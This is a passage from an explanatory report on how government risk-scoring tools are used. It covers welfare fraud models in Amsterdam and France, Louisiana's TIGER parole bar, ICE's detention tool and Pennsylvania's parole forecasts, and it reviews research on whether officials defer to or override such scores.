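The training data plausibly explains the surplus of flags. More than half of the cases in it were worth investigating, while the city's staff had been flagging only about 7% of beneficiaries. The model was therefore badly calibrated, and a cut-off of 0.56 flagged too many people. A higher cut-off could have fixed that. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though some of it may be due to chance because the pilot was so short. The city ran the journalists' tests on its own computers for privacy reasons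 and could not fully reproduce its earlier results, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

Amsterdam had more staff review a flagged case before imposing a sanction than the Dutch tax authorities did. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application was worth investigating, a second investigated it, and a third, from another department, made the decision. Staff also had training and written instructions meant to prevent automation bias. The city last edited the entry in September 2025, nearly two years after it shelved the project, but the entry still includes the claim that the model assesses applications better than a staff member does.

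### France's search for overpayments

CNAF, the French family benefits fund, calculates a risk score every month for each of the 13.8 million households it pays. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) describes the new version, which local offices began using in January 2026. This version predicts whether a household has been overpaid by at least €600 over at least six months, intentionally or not.

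This makes the base-rate problem much smaller. CNAF found such overpayments in 18% of the files it checked at random. If a model caught 70% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the other households, as in the example above, 61% of its flags would be right. But most households with such overpayments have made a mistake rather than committed fraud. In 2024, local offices made 166,000 checks based on the previous model and classed 7% of the cases as fraud.

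CNAF also has better data than the two Dutch cities, which trained their models on people officials had already chosen to investigate. CNAF checks 6,000 random files a year and built the new model from two years of these checks, so its data could include errors by people no investigator would have suspected.

The model is a logistic regression. In the version for older payments, a household that receives more than €250 a month of *prime d'activité*, a top-up for low-paid workers, has 2.7 times the odds of a large overpayment, compared with one that receives none. A child over 19 at home multiplies the odds by another 1.5, so a household with both has about four times the odds. CNAF attributes much of the extra risk to complicated rules that require people to declare their income every quarter, so the score partly measures how hard a benefit is to claim correctly.

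France now fills in these declarations with data from employers, which should prevent many of the errors. However, claimants who correct their employers' mistakes could come under suspicion. A claimant's score rises by a factor of 2.9 if they repeatedly lower the pre-filled figures by more than €150 a month without an official verifying the change.

CNAF left out sex, address and nationality, but some groups still get high scores more often than others. Under the previous model, single-parent families made up 49% of the households in the top 1% of scores but accounted for only 27% of large overpayments, according to CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025). Single parents have large overpayments more often than average (31% of files, against 18%), but checking only the highest scores makes the difference in who gets checked much larger. The ethics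 committee's working group expected their share to fall to between 40% and 43% if CNAF checked five times as many households.

The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, has been asked to decide whether this is unlawful discrimination. CNAF argues that the targeting is a justified way to correct payments with limited staff. La Quadrature du Net, the digital rights group leading the case, replies that CNAF acknowledged discriminatory effects in a 2025 internal study, and wants the court to refer the matter to the EU's Court of Justice (*CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm*, 2026). CNAF published the source code of its current model on January 15, 2026.

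CNAF's *Bilan 2025 de la prévention et de la lutte contre la fraude* (2026) reports that local offices detected €508.8 million of fraud in 2025, up from €449.2 million. But only about a quarter of the fraud cases they found in 2024 came from checks based on the score, so the financial results don't settle whether the score is worth having.

### Do investigators treat a flag as evidence of guilt?

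Agencies usually answer criticism of their models by pointing to the official who makes the decision. In a February 2024 analysis, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in a model that flags requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. After releasing the analysis, the department said that a member of staff always makes the final decision, but that does not show how often staff disagree with the flag.

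There is very little evidence on whether a flag makes investigators more willing to find a claimant guilty. The audits of the models used in Rotterdam, Amsterdam and France examined whom the models flagged, but did not measure this effect. Experiments on civil servants come closer to testing it, but they use hypothetical cases.

The most relevant published figure comes from France, where inspectors get a list of households ranked from highest to lowest risk. They may depart from the list, for example to plan an efficient round of home visits. Under the previous model, 37% of households with scores of 0.9 or more had still not been checked after a year. CNAF's ethics working group took this as a sign that decisions to check were not automatic. It could equally mean that inspectors ran out of time, or that some households were exempt because they had been checked recently. Inspectors checked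 nearly everyone in the top 1%, which suggests that they followed the list closely for the highest-risk households. These figures show whom inspectors checked, but not what they concluded after opening the file.

Amsterdam's city staff decided which flags were wrong. They rejected between a third and two-fifths of the original model's flags in the table above, so they clearly did not treat a flag as proof. But the flags may still have led them to confirm some innocent applications, in which case the true error rates were higher than the table shows.

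An agency could test whether a model's flags influence investigators by giving the same files to two groups and telling only one group which claimants the model had flagged. If that group found more fraud in the flagged files than the other group did, the flags would have changed its judgement. The agency would then need to review the files on which the groups disagreed to learn whether the extra findings were correct.

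## What happens when a score is binding or hard to contradict?

A benefit investigator can check the file and discover that a flag was wrong. Other officials have less freedom to reject a score, or use that freedom less. In Louisiana, a risk score can end a prisoner's case before the parole board hears it. US immigration officers could disagree with their risk tool, but their agency stopped the tool from recommending release. Prison staff in Catalonia may reject a score but seldom do. Pennsylvania's parole board could ignore the forecasts it received.

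### Louisiana's bar on parole

Since August 2024, Louisiana prisoners have been able to go before the parole board only if a scoring system called TIGER rates them as low risk. In April 2025, ProPublica and Verite News reported that about 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, though not all of them were otherwise eligible for parole. Seven national experts told the reporters that no other state uses scores to automatically rule out large parts of its prison population from parole consideration.

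The rule binds the board in only one direction. A moderate rating bars a prisoner from a hearing, but the board can still refuse a prisoner with a low rating after hearing his case.

TIGER stands for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. The state corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) developed it with a $1.75 million federal grant, under a program to help states reduce their prison populations. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, told ProPublica that the plan was to provide the people most likely to reoffend with many services, such as addiction counselling, therapy and job training.

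Critics are only partly right that the state has turned a rehabilitation tool into a punitive one. According to LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021), the score had guided parole decisions since 2018. In 2016, a favourable score had already helped Nordyke win the release of a man sentenced to life at 15. The creators therefore accepted that TIGER would influence parole, and they promoted it as a way of getting low-risk people out. The 2024 law made the score decisive, but only when it counts against the prisoner.

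LSU says TIGER is at least 80% accurate, compared with 62% for the 13-question tool it replaced. A legislator can't tell from either figure how many people rated moderate risk would return to prison. If 35 out of 100 would, the bar denies a hearing to 65 people who would have stayed out.

By the time a prisoner applies, he also can't change most of the facts in the score, which include his crimes, work history, age at first arrest and past parole revocations. Nothing he does in prison to rehabilitate himself counts. Prisoners with poor work histories or drug convictions score worse, and the economist Megan Stevenson told ProPublica that this makes poor people less eligible for parole than wealthier ones.

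### Two prisoners with the same rating

Calvin Alexander, who is 70, nearly blind and uses a wheelchair, was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence on drug charges when the law took effect. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and kept a clean disciplinary record. He had a hearing scheduled for September 2024, but two months before it, officials wrote to tell him that his moderate rating made him ineligible. He had violated an earlier parole by drinking and staying out after curfew, and TIGER gives such violations considerable weight.

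Alonzo Allen had a similar record and the same rating, but he came up for parole in 2021, when the score was only advisory. He was serving 40 years for drug offences and for carrying a gun, and his parole had been revoked twice. His warden praised his work on his addictions. A board member asked Allen whether he could prove the assessment wrong, and the board then voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later, he was sober and working as a truck driver, and he had not violated his parole.

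Allen's success is consistent with his moderate rating, because many people with a moderate risk never reoffend. His case shows the purpose of a hearing, where the board could hear from a warden who had watched him change. TIGER could not take that into account. We cannot judge from one well-chosen case how good the board generally was at picking such people, and ProPublica does not report how other parolees with moderate ratings fared. The bar has changed the outcome for fewer people than it covers, because some members had refused everyone with a moderate or high rating even before the law required it.

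Patrick McMath, the state senator who wrote the bill, defended it by arguing that the board received too many unrealistic petitions to give priority to the prisoners who most deserved release. ProPublica replied that the board heard 40% fewer cases in 2023 than in 2016. That weakens his argument, though a board can hear fewer cases and still have a backlog. Governor Jeff Landry, who signed the bill, regards early release as an insult to victims, and the chair of the parole board expects Landry's reforms to improve public safety.

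A stronger argument for a binding score would be that most judges in the mid-Atlantic bail study did worse than the tool at the same release rate. If parole boards are no better than those judges, following the score could free as many people with less crime. But a state that trusted TIGER for this reason would also release the low-risk prisoners whom its board turns down, whereas Louisiana's law overrules the board only when the board might be lenient.

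Sonja Starr, the law professor who criticised the use of such factors in sentencing, thinks the law may violate the US Constitution, which forbids increasing a sentence retroactively. Courts have traditionally treated the chance of parole as part of a sentence. Alexander's sentence included that chance, and he can do nothing to lower his score.

### How much of the fall in parole is due to TIGER?

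After Landry's first two years in office, ProPublica compared them with the two years before:

| | Two years before Landry | Landry's first two years |
|---|---|---|
| Parole hearings | 1,785 | 714 |
| Prisoners paroled | 858 | 185 |
| Paroled, as a share of hearings | 48% | 26% |

If the board had kept paroling 48% of the people it heard, 714 hearings would have led to about 343 releases. Fewer hearings therefore account for 515 of the 673 lost releases, and the board's lower approval rate accounts for the other 158.

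TIGER can account for only part of the first figure. The same law requires a clean disciplinary record for three years instead of one, and rejected prisoners may now have to wait five years to reapply instead of two. The board's director, Francis Abbott, also says that a 2017 reform had temporarily enlarged the pool of eligible prisoners, and that this pool was already running out. The clearest sign of TIGER's own effect is that, by mid-December 2024, the board had cancelled at least 70 hearings because of prisoners' scores. That count leaves out prisoners who never got a hearing date.

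The lower approval rate is harder to blame on TIGER. Once the bar took effect, everyone who reached a hearing had a low rating, so the board should have approved a larger share, but the share fell by almost half. A single vote can now block any release, and Landry has appointed five of the seven members. Abbott attributes the drop to the board now seeing more people convicted of violent and sexual crimes, whose cases are more complex.

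In one of these hearings, the police department that had arrested Ray Soileau supported his release, as did his mother, whom he had punched. The members voted four to one to release him, but the vote had to be unanimous, as it would have under the old law, so he stayed in prison. His TIGER rating was good enough to get him a hearing and had nothing to do with the denial.

### A tool that stopped recommending release

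An agency can change its officials' decisions by changing the tool they use, even if they remain formally free to disagree with it. In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted the Risk Classification Assessment for people held by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). According to Koulish and Evans (2022), the department intended the tool to curb detention by limiting it to people who might flee or were dangerous.

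The tool could originally recommend detaining the person, detaining them but allowing bond, releasing them, or leaving the decision to a supervisor. An officer and a supervisor then made the final decision. Hausman (2020), in *Declaration of David Hausman*, analysed New York data for a lawsuit against ICE and found that the tool last recommended bond on February 13, 2015 and last recommended release on June 5, 2017.

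*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman 2025) measures the national effect of the 2017 change by comparing decisions made just before and just after it. The share of people released, outright or on bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. The people ICE arrested and the officers who decided their cases should have been much the same on June 4 as on June 6, so the sudden drop points to the software rather than to a gradual change in policy.

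Agreement rates are a misleading measure of the tool's influence. Hausman reports that before the change, officers had rejected well over half of its release recommendations and almost none of its detention recommendations. Afterwards, the tool recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases, and officers nearly always complied, but they would have detained most of these people anyway. The change affected about five in every 100 decisions, which amounted to half of all releases.

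After the change, supervisors also more often overruled ICE officers who wanted to release someone. Bail judges have no such supervisor. Hausman suggests that the officers' lack of independence may explain why they almost never rejected advice to detain, a pattern he has not seen in any other setting.

The missing release option may not explain the whole drop, because ICE changed how the tool scored flight risk at the same time. If an immigrant's flight risk was medium under the old scoring and high under the new, an officer who detained him might have been following the new recommendation or reacting to the higher score. ICE also made the tool refer two-thirds fewer cases to supervisors. Albright did not face the scoring problem in Kentucky, where the risk calculation stayed the same.

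### What happened to low-risk people in New York

The New York data show how much can change before anyone touches the recommendation. The table covers people the tool rated low for both danger and flight risk, with percentages calculated from the counts in Hausman's declaration.

| Year | People rated low on both | Tool recommended release | Detained without bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 (from January 7) | 151 | 37% | 44% |
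| 2014 | 331 | 71% | 35% |
| 2015 | 124 | 64% | 76% |
| 2016 | 113 | 73% | 58% |
| 2017 | 244 | 61% | 85% |
| 2018 | 163 | 0% | 97% |
| 2019 (to September) | 70 | 0% | 96% |

Detention of these people more than doubled in 2015, although the tool still recommended release for nearly two-thirds of them. It had never recommended bond for this group, so losing the bond option that year did not change its advice to officers about them. In 2017, the tool recommended release for 148 people before losing that option in June. ICE released or offered bond to only 36 over the whole year. Officers in New York had therefore turned against release before the tool stopped recommending it.

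Among everyone the New York office assessed, detention without bond also rose, from 60% in 2014 to 92% in 2015. The tool could no longer recommend bond, which may explain some of that rise. But outright releases fell from 26% to 6%, even though the tool could still recommend release. ICE may have been arresting different people by then, or its managers may have wanted more of them detained.

Hausman told the court that the change in the tool's recommendations had "precipitated" the change in final decisions. The New York counts support this only weakly, because so much of the change in decisions came before the change in recommendations. His national study is better evidence because it tests for a sudden break on one date.

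News coverage of the lawsuit made the tool look more directly responsible than it was. The Intercept (2020) reported that the algorithm had recommended detention without bond for 53% of low-risk people before June 2017 and 97% afterwards, but these are the shares that officials actually detained. In 2018, the tool recommended detention for only 19 of the 163 low-risk people in New York and left the decision on the other 144 to a supervisor. ICE detained 158 of the 163, so it detained at least 139 people without a recommendation from the tool to do so.

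In Virginia, judges became harsher towards people whose leniency box was not ticked. Supervisors in New York may likewise have taken a missing release recommendation as a reason to detain. They may also have known what the agency wanted without the tool.

The agency also influenced the tool. Evans and Koulish (2020), who were the first to publish the tool's scoring method, argue in *Manipulating Risk* that political preferences drove it more than risk did. *The Human Factor*, another study of the tool, finds that officers' working context affected both how they used the algorithm and how ICE edited it. If an agency adjusts a tool until it matches what officers already do, agreement will rise even if the tool hasn't changed any officer's decisions.

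The New York figures end in September 2019, so they are no guide to how ICE uses the tool now.

### Scores that officials may reject but seldom do

Catalonia has used RisCanvi in its prisons since 2009. It uses 43 facts about a prisoner to classify him as at low, medium or high risk of returning to prison on a new sentence within five years. Staff consider the result when writing reports for judges, who consider those reports when, for example, a prisoner asks for parole. Unlike TIGER, RisCanvi includes 23 facts that can change during a sentence, such as education.

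Staff do not have to agree with RisCanvi, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that their evaluations seem to match it in the great majority of cases. It gives no exact rate, and even an exact rate would not show whether staff were deferring to the score or had independently reached the same conclusion. The research profile of Carlos Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied the system, calls it the centrepiece of the process that leads to a parole petition. Castillo writes that RisCanvi is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient. If staff would have been stricter on their own, deferring to RisCanvi would help some prisoners get out.

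A score that is binding or hard to contradict harms the people it rates too high. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, cite an external audit of the risk tool RisCanvi. The audit found significant differences in false positive rates between Spanish nationals and foreigners, and found that the tool misses many people who return to prison. Prisoners are supposed to be re-evaluated every six months, but most have longer gaps in their records, so someone who has made progress may still carry an old score.

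Singh and Castillo also examine how far a prisoner's rating depends on which model the authorities choose. Several models can be equally accurate overall and still give the same prisoner different ratings. If one rates him high-risk and another low-risk, the authorities have no statistical reason to prefer the rating that keeps him in prison. The researchers used the records of more than 17,500 releases, about 17 times as many as were used to develop RisCanvi, to build a set of simple points scales and compare their predictions.

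The models' predictions differed much less than they could have in theory, so the choice of model would make little difference for most prisoners. For the remaining cases, Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the equally good models assigns. This rule would matter more in Louisiana than in Catalonia, because a Louisiana prisoner just above the cutoff cannot ask anyone for an exception. Progress in rehabilitation is also guaranteed to lower the score in the new models, unlike in the current RisCanvi.

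Spanish police use a different tool, VioGén, to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner. A low score can mean less protection, so an officer who wrongly defers to it leaves a woman exposed instead of detaining someone needlessly. Officers reportedly change the ratings rarely. To learn whether officers defer to the ratings, the police could have them record their own assessments before seeing VioGén's, as in the laboratory experiments. Counting later attacks would not be enough, because protection may keep a woman with a high score safe.

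*El Estado algorítmico*, a study of Spanish public administration that covers both tools, argues that the efficiency of algorithms weakens officials' capacity to decide. It draws on legal sources, technical assessments and institutional documents, which can show what officials are allowed to do but not what they would have decided without a score.

Agencies can also make disagreeing more work than agreeing. The UK Home Office reportedly requires staff to give written reasons when they reject the advice of its immigration case tool, but not when they accept it. This could discourage rejections, but a similar rule in Kentucky did not stop judges from overriding recommendations of leniency in more than half of cases. A two-word reason was enough in Kentucky, so the effect may depend on how much an official has to write and who reads it.

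### Forecasts that Pennsylvania's board could ignore

Pennsylvania's rule was almost the opposite of Louisiana's. State law required parole board members to use their own discretion in each case. From 2012, they also received machine learning forecasts of whether a prisoner would be arrested for a violent crime, for another crime, or not at all. Each forecast came with a rating of how consistently the program made that prediction for the prisoner.

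Because the forecasts arrived gradually, some prisoners' forecasts were ready in time for their parole interviews in the second half of 2012 and others' were not. This created something close to an experiment, and *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (Berk, 2016) compared the two groups. Among 14,283 prisoners having their first review, the board paroled 62% of those without a forecast and 58% of those with one.

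Even this small difference may overstate the effect. Officials had prioritized forecasts for people convicted of violence, who made up 54% of the group with forecasts and 34% of the group without. The board paroled such people about 10 percentage points less often than others. That 20-point difference would therefore lower the parole rate of the group with forecasts by about two points, or half of the gap.

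The forecasts may still have changed the board's decisions about individuals. The program predicted with high confidence that some prisoners not serving time for violence would be arrested for it. The board paroled 54% of them without the forecast and 39% with it. Among prisoners serving time for violence, the same forecast made almost no difference (40% without it and 41% with it), perhaps because the board already regarded them as dangerous. But when the program predicted violence with only moderate confidence, the board paroled 61% of the prisoners serving time for violence without the forecast and 43% with it. A less certain forecast should not matter more than a confident one, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

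Berk also tried to estimate how many decisions would have been different if the board had had forecasts in every case. He trained a model on the board's decisions in cases with forecasts and applied it to the cases without them. The model predicted denial for 17% of the people the board had released and parole for 48% of those it had refused. He infers that the forecasts could have changed a substantial number of decisions, though he warns against taking the figures literally.

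The projected reversals are weaker evidence than he allows. Together they make up about 29% of all the cases, but models of this kind got about 30% of the board's actual decisions wrong. The reversals could therefore all be ordinary model errors, and there would be about as many of them if the forecasts had changed nothing.

His results on new arrests are more striking. After the forecasts became available, the odds that a parolee would be arrested for a nonviolent crime while under supervision, compared with no arrest, fell by 19%, and the odds for a violent crime fell by 34%. By his figures, there were about 30 arrests per 100 parolees instead of 35. Berk asks whether this is too good to be true, since the board's decisions seemed to change so little. He answers that the arrest data cover a longer period, in which members had more time to get used to the forecasts.

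Something else may also have changed in parole supervision at about the same time, although Berk, who helped develop the forecasts, knew of no such change. Board members also received training on how to use the forecasts, which may have led them to read the rest of the file more carefully. They already had another risk score, the LSI-R, and parole guidelines built up over thirty years, so much of the information in the forecasts was not new to them.

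Even when the program confidently predicted that a prisoner would be arrested for violence, the board granted parole in about two in five cases. Under a rule like Louisiana's, none of these prisoners would have had a hearing.

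## Why do officials follow some scores and disregard others?

US immigration officers accepted nearly every recommendation to detain, while Pennsylvania's parole board released about two in five of the prisoners whose arrest for violence its program had predicted with high confidence. Researchers have several explanations for such differences, and each predicts a different pattern. Officials who use scores as information would change their minds mostly when they are unsure. Those who trust computers too much would follow a score even when the file contradicts it. Those defending their professional standing would resist even accurate scores, and those who fear blame would choose whatever is safest for themselves.

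### Advice as information

In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) showed online participants 50 real defendants from ProPublica's Broward County data. Participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, saw a program's prediction, and then answered again. The researchers had trained the program themselves and told participants it was correct for 68% of defendants.

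Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that participants changed 7% of their predictions after seeing the program's advice. This figure understates how persuasive the advice was, because participants who already agreed with the program had no reason to change. If they had initially agreed in 70 of 100 cases, for example, seven changes would mean they gave way in nearly a quarter of the 30 disagreements.

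The advice mainly moved people towards predicting that a defendant would not reoffend. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that the presumption of innocence makes people readier to accept favourable predictions about a defendant. But the favourable predictions were less reliable. Going by their published counts, the program was correct about 23 of the 32 people it predicted would not reoffend (72%), compared with 15 of the 18 it predicted would (83%).

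In a second study, participants learned after each case whether the defendant had reoffended. This feedback did not make them follow the program more, even when its early advice was mostly right, although someone who uses advice as information should rely on it more after seeing it succeed. In a third study, paying participants for correct answers did not make them more responsive to the program's advice, but paying them to agree with it did. An agency that rewards staff for agreeing with a tool could therefore raise the agreement rate without convincing anyone that the tool is right.

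Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked 554 people to estimate the chance that a defendant would miss court or be arrested before trial. Each participant read 25 short profiles, and a randomly chosen group also saw a risk score. The researchers measured the score's influence on the estimates for each defendant as

influence = (*t* − *c*)/(*r* − *c*)

where *r* is the score, *c* is the average estimate from people who did not see it, and *t* is the average from people who did. If people estimate 40% without the score, the score is 60%, and people who see it estimate 50%, the influence is one half.

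People who saw the scores predicted better than people who did not, but worse than the scores alone. They were also poor judges of when they needed help. The more confident participants were in their own performance, the worse they tended to do, and their opinions of the tool's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy. This is a problem for the information account, because people can rely on a score in the right cases only if they know which cases those are.

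Officials may behave differently from people recruited online. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) points out that crowdworkers are not representative of experts and only make predictions, whereas officials make decisions. The best support for the information account comes from real work in the Colorado child protection trial, where showing scores helped almost exclusively in complicated cases.

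*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in college admissions, which involves no coercion. The experiment used two models that were about equally accurate but gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants, and randomly varied which model's score admissions officers saw on each of 19,545 applications. Showing officers the higher of the two scores did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters, so a difference of one or two points may have added little to what they knew. Because every application came with a score, the experiment cannot show whether having a score at all made a difference.

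### Too much trust, or trust in the wrong cases

Automation bias can mean failing to notice that a tool has gone wrong, or following it despite evidence that it has. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received advice that conflicted with other evidence about a case, and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They were no more willing to follow the algorithm than the expert, both in the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, and in the third, with 1,345 civil servants. This is good evidence against the idea that people trust algorithms more than human experts, though people could still trust both too much.

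Lee and colleagues cite a less reassuring finding by Sele and Chugunova, that people overseeing an automated system were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. Officials responded differently in the two real cases of miscalculated scores. Allegheny County's hotline workers, who had the correct family records in front of them, often made up for scores that were too low. Dutch probation officers, whose training had disparaged their judgement, did not notice OXREC's faults for years.

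The selective adherence hypothesis is that officials will follow a score when it confirms what they already believe about a group. In the second Dutch experiment, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest had made them more alert to discrimination. If so, the civil servants' result may not hold in other countries or at other times.

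Green and Chen found a similar pattern by race. Their profiles stated each defendant's race, although the tool did not use it. When a score was higher than participants' own estimates, it influenced those estimates 25.9% more strongly for black defendants than for white ones. For example, if it moved estimates 40% of the way towards the score for white defendants, it would move them about 50% of the way for black defendants. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to give an estimate above the tool's score when the defendant was black.

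Judges' responses to risk scores have also varied with the defendant's wealth. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) gave judges a hypothetical sentencing case and found that a risk assessment made them less likely to incarcerate a relatively affluent defendant but more likely to incarcerate a relatively poor one. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, cites this study as part of growing evidence that risk tools mainly benefit white and better-off defendants.

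A risk score can change a decision without changing an official's forecast, by leading the official to give that forecast more weight. For example, a judge might see poverty as a reason for mercy until a score draws attention to what poverty predicts. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) raises the concern that scores could make people care more about reducing risk and less about other goals. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a conference talk on their research, reports that participants who saw scores became more averse to risk.

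Selective adherence is harder to find in court records. Lee and colleagues describe work by Albright in which Kentucky judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation and set harsher bond conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. But part of a statewide gap like this can arise from differences between areas, even if each judge treats everyone alike. Garrett and Monahan report, from Stevenson's study of the same state, that mostly white rural areas used the tool to release people more than cities did. In the Colorado trial, low scores may have led workers to question their assumptions about Black families, which would be the opposite of selective adherence.

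### Professional judgement and distrust

Judges who see prediction as part of their craft may resist even an accurate tool. Garrett and Monahan summarise a small survey of 137 judges in 37 states, many of whom believed their own judgement was more accurate than a statistical assessment.

Judges who use the PSA show similar confidence in their own judgment, though they are more polite about the tool. For *The Intuitive-Override Model* (2021), DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues interviewed judges in three cities that had adopted the PSA early, one on the East Coast, one in the Midwest and one on the West Coast. Every judge found some value in it. The most enthusiastic recommended it for younger and less experienced colleagues, but mostly took it as confirmation of what they had already decided. Several wanted to depart from it in domestic violence cases, where they looked for police reports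 and the victim's statement. One was inclined to release people charged with minor nuisance offences despite their high scores, because the same people kept returning to court.

DeMichele and colleagues interpret the interviews using a model, drawn from earlier experiments on judges, in which people decide quickly by intuition unless something makes them stop and think. They hope that a risk score can do this. Their study does not test this, and the interviews give some reason for doubt. A judge who values the PSA because it agrees with him is not using it to check his intuition. The score may make a judge stop and think only when it surprises him, which is also when he is most likely to decide that it has missed something.

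One judge estimated that judges are right 50% of the time, the tool about 60%, and the two together about 80%. Nothing in the research supports the 80% figure. In Dane County's randomised trial, showing a judge the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) did not measurably improve decisions.

Garrett and Monahan's survey of Virginia judges helps to separate distrust of risk scores from other reasons for ignoring them. They wrote to all 161 of the state's circuit judges about the worksheet that identifies low-risk drug and property offenders, and 85 replied. About eight in ten said that sentences for such offenders should take account of the risk of a new crime, and a similar share were familiar with the worksheet. Around half always or almost always considered its result, and another third usually did. About half said they relied equally on the worksheet and their own experience, while a third relied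 mainly on experience. One judge compared risk assessment to consulting psychics, but these answers suggest that most of those who replied did not share that view.

Many judges blamed a lack of options instead. Seven in ten rated the treatment programs and other alternatives in their area as less than adequate, and three-quarters said better options would change their sentences. One reported a 13-week wait for a first mental health appointment. Garrett and Monahan also cite a study of juvenile courts in which overrides were especially common where program places were scarce. Judges facing such shortages may believe the score but have nowhere to send a low-risk offender.

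A shortage of treatment places cannot fully explain why some Virginia judges disregard low-risk scores. Of the low-risk people who did get an alternative sentence, 86% got supervised probation and 47% got jail instead of prison, often in combination, and neither requires a treatment place. Individual judges gave alternatives to between 7% and 85% of low-risk offenders. Some of that range must come from differences in their cases and local services, but differences in attitude could also explain much of it. The state had done little to narrow those differences in attitude, since new judges' training on the worksheet consisted of two slides.

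Sociologists who have watched people at work find resistance that has little to do with accuracy. Christin (2017) studied criminal justice and web journalism and found that practitioners often develop ways to minimise an algorithm's effect on their daily work, according to Grgić-Hlača and colleagues. Riley describes research in which police ignored predicted crime "hot spots" or interfered with the antennae on patrol cars so that managers could not listen in. Those officers were resisting surveillance of themselves, so more accurate predictions would not have changed their behaviour.

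Brayne and Christin (2021) observed a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court. According to Lee and colleagues, the study found that where staff accepted algorithmic tools, the tools tended to move discretion to less visible parts of the organisation instead of removing it. Pruss (2023) interviewed judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania about a sentencing tool that judges largely ignored. Pruss attributes this less to distrust than to local norms and how information reached the judges. Distrust alone would not explain why courts with the same tool use it so differently.

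### Overrides before the case reaches a judge

Pretrial officers can change a recommendation, or the facts behind it, before a judge sees either. Riley interviewed 74 people who work in or around the pretrial system. Of these, 26 were supervisors and data analysts in 11 states, and 48 were in Virginia, mostly pretrial officers and supervisors but also 16 public defenders. She also shadowed officers and attended bail hearings in eight jurisdictions.

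Virginia's pretrial tool, which is separate from its sentencing worksheet, relies partly on an interview in jail. One factor is whether the defendant has a job, which officers judge differently. One told Riley that 20 hours of work a week was enough, even if the defendant paid no tax on the earnings. Another officer in the same agency required 30 hours and excluded odd jobs. The state's manual also does not specify how far back a "history of drug abuse" may go.

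Some officers use this latitude deliberately. One said that when a defendant is close to the line between release and detention, he goes back to the answers about work and drugs to "play with it and change it". He usually found that this made no difference. When it did, he sometimes gave the defendant the benefit, but not always.

The PSA needs no interview, but someone still has to decide which past offences count as violent. Suppose the shoplifting defendant scored at the beginning got his one misdemeanor conviction for a scuffle in a bar. If his county treats that as violent, he gets an extra point, which raises his total from 8 to 9 and his score for new arrest from 5 to 6, the highest on the scale. In one state that Riley describes, some counties receive finished PSA scores and others calculate them from raw data with little guidance, so defendants with the same record could get different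 scores.

A defendant may also end up with no score. Pretrial officers suspected that jail staff sometimes falsely reported that people had refused an interview, to avoid arranging one. A public defender said that courts then held the supposed lack of cooperation against the client.

Riley counts all of these as overrides, along with the official kind, and describes them by four attributes:

- Formality is the extent to which rules or conventions govern the behaviour.
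- Traceability is whether it leaves a record, and whether the record identifies the officer.
- Observability is who can see it, such as the judge or the public.
- Enforceability is whether it breaks an explicit rule.

In Virginia, an officer who formally disagrees with the tool enters a different recommendation in the state's case system and justifies it to the court in a short paragraph, so the override is traceable and visible to the judge. An officer who instead reinterprets "employed" leaves only an ordinary-looking answer. The judge cannot see that anyone made a choice, and the loose wording makes it hard to show that the officer broke a rule.

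Limits on formal overrides can lead officials to use their discretion in these less visible ways. Under state guidelines, Virginia's officers should not override more than 15% of recommendations, but they can add written comments on aggravating or mitigating circumstances without making a formal override. Kentucky calculates scores centrally, but its officers still write reports that can persuade a judge to depart from those scores.

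These hidden changes also distort the statistics on how often judges agree with the tool. If an officer adjusts an answer so that the tool recommends release, and the judge releases the defendant, the court's data count this as the judge following the tool, even though the recommendation was really the officer's.

Fear of blame explains many of the formal overrides that officers described. Several would not recommend bond for people charged with crimes such as rape or child sexual abuse, even when the tool recommended release. One said he would rather "let the judge override me", so that nobody could blame the pretrial agency if the defendant attacked someone. A judge who reads that recommendation as an expert's opinion about the defendant is misled, because the officer made it to protect the agency. Another agency printed a disclaimer on every report saying that the computer's recommendation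 did not reflect the views of its staff.

This complements Albright's account of Kentucky, in which a lenient recommendation lets judges share the blame for releasing someone. That protection may be too weak when the charge is alarming enough. Garrett and Monahan cite a review by journalists of more than 1,500 Chicago cases. Judges set bail for 98% of people charged with gun possession, while the risk tool recommended it for about 5%. Fear of blame would explain that gap, but so would a sincere belief that people with guns are dangerous.

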